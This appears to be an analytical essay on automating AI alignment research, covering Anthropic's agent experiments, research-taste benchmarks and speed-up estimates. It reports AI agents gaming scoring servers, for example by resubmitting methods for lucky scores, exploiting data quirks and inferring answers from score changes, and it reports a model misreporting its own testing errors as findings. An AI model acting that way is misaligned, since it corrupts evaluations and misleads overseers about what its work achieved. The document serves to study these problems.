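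METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic in 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research there (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They saw internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other researchers can't check the missing evidence or build on it.

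Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how compute is divided. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the first evaluators have begun work and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

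This should make it easier to find out what happens inside companies, but it doesn't open their models to alignment research in general. Evaluators check a company's claims and practices, whereas a university group with a new training method needs to retrain a model, measure the result and publish it in enough detail for others to repeat. Companies have reasons to refuse, since stolen weights could help competitors or criminals. They could reduce that risk by running the group's experiments on their own machines and returning only the results, though this would use their staff time and compute on someone else's project.

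Outsiders can get compute more easily than access to frontier models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a computing cluster that supported 77 safety papers in 2024, according to the online guide *Safety Research & Resources*. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) noted that one group was spending millions more on compute for safety research. Such money pays for many experiments on open-weight models, but researchers can't use it to test whether the results hold for a closed model they aren't allowed to retrain.

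### Which alignment research needs the most compute

The need for compute and the need for permission vary separately from one kind of research to another.

| Kind of research | Experiment compute | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models from the start in different ways | Very high | A company's full training system |
| Finding most of the features inside a large model | Very high | The model's weights |
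| Fine-tuning a large closed model | Low to high, depending on the method | Permission to retrain it |
| Testing behaviour in staged dilemmas | Usually moderate | Ordinary use of the model is often enough |
| Fine-tuning small open-weight models | Low | Anyone can download them |
| Definitions and proofs | Almost none | None |

Theoretical research needs the least compute and access to frontier models. Theorists may still want a lot of AI labour to search for proofs, which also takes compute, but they can buy it without special permission. Africa thinks most of the research programmes he describes are held back by the difficulty of turning a vague concern into a precise question. Researchers in three of the five say explicitly that they haven't found the right questions, and more chips would help with that only if AI became good at judging which questions matter.

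Anthropic's study of blackmail shows that fine-tuning can depend more on permission than on compute. The most efficient version of its training used only 3 million tokens, whereas companies train large models on trillions. A well-funded outside group could probably have afforded a similar study, even with many repeated runs, but would have needed Anthropic's permission to retrain the model.

Compute is more clearly the limit when researchers want to change how a large model learns from the start. For example, they might remove stories about rogue machines from the original training text and see whether the finished model behaves better as an agent. Testing each such change at full size requires at least one extra training run. Only a few companies can afford that, and each run uses chips that could otherwise have trained a more capable model or served customers. Researchers therefore try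 these changes first on small models, where AI agents can also run the most experiments.

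## What AI research agents have achieved on measurable alignment problems

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments to find out how much alignment research AI agents can do by themselves. Both used problems whose results a computer could score. Teams of Claude agents proposed methods, tested them on small models, saw their scores and tried again. Both times they scored higher than the human researchers Anthropic compared them with. Because the agents made labour plentiful, the results can show how much extra labour helps and what then becomes the constraint.

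### Learning from a weaker teacher

If AI systems come to understand many tasks better than people do, people will have to train them with corrections that are partly wrong. Researchers simulate this with two existing models in a setup called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, some incorrectly. A stronger model then trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model uses what it learned in earlier training to become more accurate than the weak one.

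Wen and colleagues built their April experiment around this problem. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters, or weights, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, points out that a student would score 0 if it imitated its teacher perfectly, errors included.

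Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours. Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a separate server that returned a score. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in AI usage and model training.

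The human work may have cost nearly as much. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, that comes to $16,800, excluding computing costs. So the agents scored about four times as high for a similar sum. But the people had a narrower job, because they only tuned existing methods while the agents could also invent new ones. Nobody knows how much the people would have improved their score with another month.

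The agents made several approaches work that the researchers had expected to fail. One, which achieved a PGR of 0.75, checks whether the teacher's label for an example matches its labels for other examples that the student represents similarly. It then trains the student only on the half of the data that looks most trustworthy. Wen and colleagues found this method alien but could still follow it. Checking the agents' methods took them far less time than devising those methods would have.

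The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method works. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some reran a method with many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Others exploited accidental patterns in the data or worked out some of the correct answers from changes in their scores. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a less technical account of the experiment, says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

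### New data and a production model

A better test of the methods is to try them on data the agents never practised on. The team applied two of them to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

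The team also tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team reports no production test of the winning method, which scored 0.97. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the most effective one.

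This method can correct the labels only if the student has fairly clear preferences of its own before training. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly by making the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. One attempt can't show whether the method or its implementation was at fault.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

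In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train away ten familiar alignment failures instead of working on one open problem. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obedience to instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. The agents trained small models, with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, that anyone can download.

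For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing methods. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one advanced chip. Before training, the agent had to describe the method in a short paper, so it couldn't invent a justification after seeing the result. Another AI checked whether the code matched the description and followed the rules, which banned using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

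The score was the share of the gap that a method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them. With three benchmarks this is

score = (c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

where each c is the share closed on one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. If it makes no progress on the third, it scores zero.

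Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost all of the automated audits, in which an AI invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

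For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The $4 covers only the AI model and not the chip it trains on, which is one reason it is so far below April's $22. Running all five agents for 6.4 hours, each with a chip at $3 an hour, would have cost about $225, while a single human idea could cost up to $1,200.

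The comparison favours the agents, though, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. Someone who learned this after a first attempt might well have fixed the problem.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still score about 8 points above average. Some of the agents' reported leads over humans depend on which results Anthropic compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

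The check on general abilities was fairly loose and let through most losses smaller than 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by about 10 to 12 points on half of the failures. Some of the extra safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

Rule-breaking was less of a problem than in April. A monitoring AI found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the team excluded all 39 from the reported results. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where attempts to cheat still tend to show up, though that may change with future models.

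### Starting directions and human ideas

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether it helps to tell agents where to start. In April, each of the nine agents got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Another nine agents, given no directions, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

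The April comparison varied how widely the agents spread out, while the August one varied who chose the starting point. In August, all five agents on a team started from the same human idea, so the number of starting points did not vary.

A smaller August experiment on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, more closely resembles the April one. In seven teams each agent had a different human idea, in seven the agents shared one idea, and in seven they had none. The researchers sorted the agents' methods into eight types and measured how evenly each team used them. The teams with different ideas, five per team, began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally used types, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team had narrowed to the equivalent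 of about 1.3 types. Teams with human ideas did no better than teams without.

In April, by contrast, the agents with assigned directions kept exploring different approaches. Exploring probably also helped them more, because most of the published methods the researchers tried had a PGR of only about 0.2, so a good solution had to come from elsewhere. In August the literature already contained promising remedies, and the agents found them whichever direction they started from. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chance may also explain part of the April result, because it compares only one team of each kind.

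The starting points also differed in how specific they were. While developing the April experiment, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas, and agents that worked from this pool did much worse than agents given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents wasted effort on them. In August, agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change it.

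So the August result shows only that one more idea from an experienced person added little to what the literature already offered. It doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because every team began by reading published research. The April team without directions also illustrates the diminishing returns to parallel work, which the exponent λ represents in the formula for new ideas. Nine copies of one model contributed much less than nine researchers who think differently would have, though giving each copy a vague suggestion fixed much of the problem in that case.

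### What became cheap

On these problems, labour is no longer scarce. Five agents can run for two days for under $1,000 plus the cost of chips, and test more methods in that time than a small human team could. Those who think experienced researchers are the scarcest input could reply that people able to do this kind of work were never scarce. In March, a month before the first results, Africa predicted that AI would soon take over technical execution, making senior researchers with good judgement more valuable, and urged funders to stop paying for capacity to implement ideas.

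Africa's argument fits the experiments in one respect, because people had already turned each vague worry into something a computer could score. But the agents chose which methods to try, and on the August problems they chose about as well without an experienced person's idea as with one.

Ideas also became easy to produce, at least ideas for improving a known kind of method. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model learned to respond to the statement's truth and not to the pressure. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from the chance to refine a method repeatedly.

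In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues also made the agents more original by having an AI judge reject any method that wasn't surprising enough. The winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In the audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Agents can now produce plenty of unusual ideas, but researchers still need a way to find the good ones.

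None of this supplies the kind of idea that Soares and Wentworth think is missing. Every agent was scored on how well it solved a problem that someone had already defined, so it could not earn a better score by discovering that researchers had been asking the wrong question.

### Whether tests have become the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They want evaluations on which agents can work to raise their scores without finding methods that succeed only on the test. If they are right, better evaluations should now help alignment research more than additional agent labour does. The August study contains some direct evidence on this.

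One team of agents working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on an unseen one, and it did worse than the untrained model on another. Three teams working on jailbreaks each had a different single benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over to unseen benchmarks. Gains did carry over in the main experiment, where agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. The three jailbreak teams proposed 1,188 methods between them, so they had no shortage of labour, and more benchmarks would have helped them more than more attempts.

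For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points in the ranking. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

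Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores kept rising but audit results hardly changed. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, in which case further labour spent on them would add little. But the models might also have been too small to become any safer, or the gains might have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Chen and colleagues did not run experiments that could distinguish between these explanations.

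In a separate run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour together. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the team rejected it because the model had also started refusing harmless requests. Without the check for such refusals, the team would have chosen the higher-scoring method and ended up with a less useful model.

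The failed production test in April only partly fits the claim about evaluation. A high score on a small chat dataset did not predict a gain in a production model, and scoring methods on several models and datasets might have exposed the weakness earlier. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets for this reason. But they also say the failure may have come from the crude way they measured the model's preferences, in which case the project lacked skilled implementation work. They also tried only one method at production scale, while the agents had tried many on the small models. A team with the resources or permission to run more production experiments might have found a method that transferred.

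In August, agents worked on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model on a general measure of ability, tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So agents' methods can work on large models when the agents experiment directly on the model they are trying to improve. However, the evidence is limited because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same audit score that Anthropic reports, the result covers only ten failures, and the team didn't test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

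This kind of work needs far more compute. In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, each of 12 agents had eight advanced chips for a week. That is about 16,000 chip-hours, or $48,000 at $3 an hour, for 341 versions of the model. Each version took an average of 47 chip-hours, compared with the half hour of training that each method got on the small models. If compute limits work on large models, better tests can partly substitute for more compute, because a small-model test that reliably predicted large-model results would save many expensive experiments.

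Time can run short in the same way. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when agents work for days. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes about three days on one chip. If each test took three days, the same search would take more than a year, unless a team had enough chips to run many tests at once.

People also had to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 answers from each one to check that it measured the right behaviour, which comes to at least 1,500 items across 30 to 50 benchmarks. Other researchers had already done the harder work of creating the benchmarks. Nobody has done that work for the fuzzy tasks described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

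Anthropic hopes weak-to-strong supervision itself will help here. If agents found a method that worked in every field, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge fuzzy work from imperfect human ratings. A method that scores 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code is not yet that general. Jan Leike, who worked on the April experiment, suggests a more direct approach in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers could list criteria for good work in an area, let agents try to meet them, and revise the list until it is so hard to game that the agents produce something interesting. For each revision, someone has to notice that a piece of research met the criteria but wasn't any good.

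## Whether AI systems can judge which alignment research is worth doing

Leike's approach needs someone who can recognize when research meets every written criterion and still isn't any good. Experienced researchers do this now. If AI systems could do it, and could also judge in advance which problems are worth the effort, they would ease the shortage of senior people and much of the shortage of feedback. A newcomer could find out that a project was doomed without waiting for a mentor. If AI systems can't make these judgments, cheap agents mainly add to the results that the same few people have to read.

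Research taste includes choosing a problem, designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems are much better at some of these than at others.

### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for safety research. It began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have led to each proposal, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer similar questions. One question came from a developer whose defences against hidden instructions did well in tests but failed against new attacks after release.

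Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from a different pair had the same preference 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, the figure was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for revised scores in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and these made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

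Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgements. They kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the labelled winner 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 chose the winner 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. The others scored as low as 41%, and none did detectably better than guessing.

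Some of the models' errors have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the question well, although they and the researchers were both told not to focus on this. According to the *TASTE* announcement, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs.

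### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Fable 5's score of 60% (n = 92) has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Fable 5 may be a modestly useful judge or hardly better than chance. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would still have been a roughly 40% chance that the best of them reached 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence that it wasn't guessing.

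The true uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs come from 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. A model that misjudges one of those proposals can get all ten of its pairs wrong. If the pairs carry as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error is about 7 points.

The human figure is also uncertain, with a standard error of 4.6 points from 85 pairs. If all the pairs are independent, the 17-point gap between researchers and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 7 points, so researchers are probably better, by anything from 3 to 30 points.

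More pairs would help, but scoring them takes time from the researchers who are supposed to be scarce. The scoring and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours, or roughly an hour for each pair that survived the filters. Bringing the standard error down to 2 points would take 600 independent pairs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this work by using scores that conference reviewers had already given to 1,099 machine-learning papers. But those scores measure whether a method is sound, which is a narrower question than whether the work is worth doing.

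Some readers of *TASTE* thought the comparison unfair to the models because the researchers had talked to one another before settling on their labels, while each model answered alone. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and couldn't search the web, so neither had given a considered opinion. A funder or research lead would normally spend much longer on a decision that commits someone to four months of work.

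### Whether expert agreement is a sound standard

Anthropic justifies scoring models by human agreement on the ground that the hardest tasks to verify have no other ground truth. How good a standard this is depends on why the experts agree. Suppose each of them picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

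Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 87%. On the same assumptions, even a perfect judge would score only 87%, because some of the labels are wrong. Fable 5's score of 60% therefore means that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. The 53% agreement on unfiltered first impressions implies that q is only 62%, so one experienced researcher's quick opinion on an ordinary pair of proposals may be about as reliable as Fable 5's judgment on the easier pairs in the benchmark.

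But the mistakes are probably not independent. The ten researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, and have probably read many of the same papers. They could agree 77% of the time because they share a preference unrelated to which research would work. A model that avoided a mistake they all made would score lower for it. If most of the field works on the wrong problems, as Wentworth thinks, its members would probably agree with one another and be wrong.

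There are signs that models trained on such labels would learn the preferences but not the reasons behind them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier judgements, the models often looked for simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like.

The recorded discussions give some idea of what a better standard would need. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search would fix those. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and running the experiment would often settle these. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which no experiment on a single proposal can settle.

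Other projects have tried to replace opinion with a measurable outcome. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a paper's worth. It would be better to measure whether the chosen experiments worked.

### Designing experiments when the problem is fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used that outcome. People and models competed on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Competitors described experiments to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote all the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Each competitor had a budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip. This setup separates the quality of competitors' research choices from their programming skill, unlike the agent experiments on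 alignment failures.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach their final score and a model reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it needed less than half the chip time of the best expert attempt. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much across the eight tasks.

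The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months since 2023. So models are rapidly getting quicker at reaching an expert's result, but are improving on that result more slowly.

This finding is important for the view that compute is scarce. A team that lets Opus 5.5 choose its experiments may get as much from its chips as it would by running them for twice as long. The finding also weakens the claim that AI has no research taste. But the tasks came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn told Claude Opus 5 on four tasks that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts, who always had the score, might have done just as badly without it.

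The models were also weak at interpreting results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress, and nothing would correct that mistake on an alignment problem without a clean score.

None of the 540 submitted solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so this result is better evidence about 40-hour tasks than about a difference between people and models. Everyone worked on an assigned problem, so the study didn't test whether a model could have chosen a good one.

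A study in political science offers a hint about whether AI systems can judge which research is worth doing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

### Where people still make a difference

Wen and colleagues argue that designing tests is becoming the bottleneck in alignment. If they are right, it matters whether agents can do it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks of research ability and revise each one ten times. To make the benchmarks hard but fair, the agent tried to lower the scores of the models that attempted its tasks, while AI judges rejected invalid or impossible versions.

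Li and colleagues varied how much help people gave at the start. One benchmark tested whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and a selection of sources | 44 | 66 |

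Without help, the agent produced a test that Opus 5 could already pass almost perfectly, so the test was useless for measuring further progress. A sentence of direction helped only a little. Detailed instructions from a person who had worked out what to measure and how helped much more, but experienced researchers have little time for that kind of work. The result is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed instructions lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84. Each benchmark also had just ten tasks, and Li and colleagues expect stronger models to need less help.

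The AI judges were useful. They noticed that one set of tasks gave away the answers in its supporting files, and that a source cited as a book chapter was really a copy of a university home page. A patient reader can find faults like these. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, agents were worse at locating where another agent had cheated.

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and marked the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the criteria in the October round. They could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as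 a key finding about the models' abilities.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A laboratory that used such a model to choose which results its researchers read would risk filling the list with the model's own weaker work.

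Epoch AI studies trends in AI rather than alignment. A score of 82% may already save its staff a lot of time, but someone still has to find the other 18%. In the pilot study, that required knowing enough about the experiment to see that the headline result was an error.

### Whether volume can replace taste

Anthropic draws a more hopeful lesson from its agents' success at learning from a weaker teacher. If experiments are cheap enough, agents may not need to know in advance which ideas are good. They can try many, including some that an experienced researcher would dismiss, and keep the ones that work.

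The argument therefore needs a score that reliably picks out the winners, and a little arithmetic shows how reliable. Let g be the share of ideas that really work, s the chance that a working idea passes the test, and f the chance that a useless one does. Among the ideas that pass, the share that really work is

g × s / (g × s + (1 − g) × f)

To use invented numbers, suppose one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI agent's does. Suppose also that a test passes 95% of working ideas and 5% of useless ones.

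| Ideas tested | Working ideas that pass | Useless ideas that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the researcher | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 from agents | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1,000 from agents, each tested twice | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |

By testing more ideas, the agents find as many working ones as the researcher does, despite having worse taste. But after one test, someone has to examine 59 results instead of 14 to find them, and if each takes a senior researcher a day, the agents have made the shortage of senior researchers worse. A second test solves this problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. Agents can run that test cheaply, which is an argument for testing many ideas.

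Repeating a test doesn't fix a flaw in the test. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it had the student model choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked, although the task was meant to test learning from imperfect labels. Both tricks would have passed any number of repeat tests. The more ideas agents try, the more likely it is that a trick like these will get the highest score. Anthropic says that automated researchers will need scores they can't tamper with and people who examine the work.

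A good way to score results isn't always enough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents made many attempts and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

Running many tests also becomes more expensive as models grow. A thousand half-hour tests like those in Anthropic's August study cost about $1,500 at $3 per chip-hour. Each version of the 32-billion-parameter model took 47 chip-hours, so a thousand tests of that size would cost $141,000. Knowing in advance which hundred to run would save most of that money.

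The case for having agents run many experiments is strongest when the experiments are small and have a score that agents can't game. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants the field to build many more such tasks for agents to take over. People would still decide which scores are worth raising, but they would have more time to design new measures, work out how AI might cause harm and make sense of surprising results.

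## How much of the time saved by AI turns into research progress

Handing well-defined experiments to agents saves researchers a lot of time, but only some of that time becomes progress. Suppose an agent takes six minutes to write a program that would have taken a researcher an hour. That task is now ten times as fast, but the value of the researcher's work rises by much less, because programming is only part of the job and this program may not have been worth an hour. The project may finish hardly any sooner if the next step is a two-day training run. The field moves faster only if the project's results are correct and other people can build on them.

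Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the research progress of the whole field. Most published figures are for single tasks or workers, and people often quote a figure for one of these three as if it applied to another.

### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program, also applies to projects. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the project runs

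1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Take a ten-month project in which coding and analysis fill seven months. If AI does that part ten times as fast, it takes 0.7 months. The project then takes 3.7 months, which is 2.7 times as fast. If the seven months of work took no time at all, the other three months would remain, and the project would be 3.3 times as fast. To finish in one month, the team would have to get the untouched work below a tenth of the original total.

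| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Project speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Project speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

A team that already uses AI for 70% of its work therefore gains little from even faster agents, and much more from agents that can help with another 20% of the work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes such a limit. Human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this review on old code, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

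*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* (Braun, June 2025) estimated that better tools for directing existing agents could make one line of alignment research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Braun's team was looking for ways to split a neural network's weights into simpler parts that people can understand. It tested each version of its method on toy models, which are very small and simple networks, then studied the scores, changed some settings and tried again. Agents could do several rounds of this on their own while people reviewed the best results.

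Two months later Braun cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2, because the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours. The scores were harder to interpret, and the researchers had to think more carefully about which version to try. Braun still believed the original figure was right for the earlier work, but had generalised too far from it.

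The same tools can produce both figures. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, a project runs 3.6 times as fast. If they do only 45% of it at that speed, it runs 1.7 times as fast. These shares are invented, and Braun's figures were personal estimates about 2025 agents. But Anthropic's alignment agents, which worked mostly on small models, could slow down on large ones for the same reasons.

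### Faster work and more valuable work

People do more of the tasks that AI has made faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes they keep doing the same tasks. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this as the familiar economic question of how people change their spending when prices change.

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time a code change takes. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight code changes.

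| What one measures | Gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Time to do the old day's work (6 hours instead of 8) | 33% |
| Value of a day's work, if value is √(documents × code changes) | 41% |
| Time to do the new day's work (8 hours instead of 12) | 50% |

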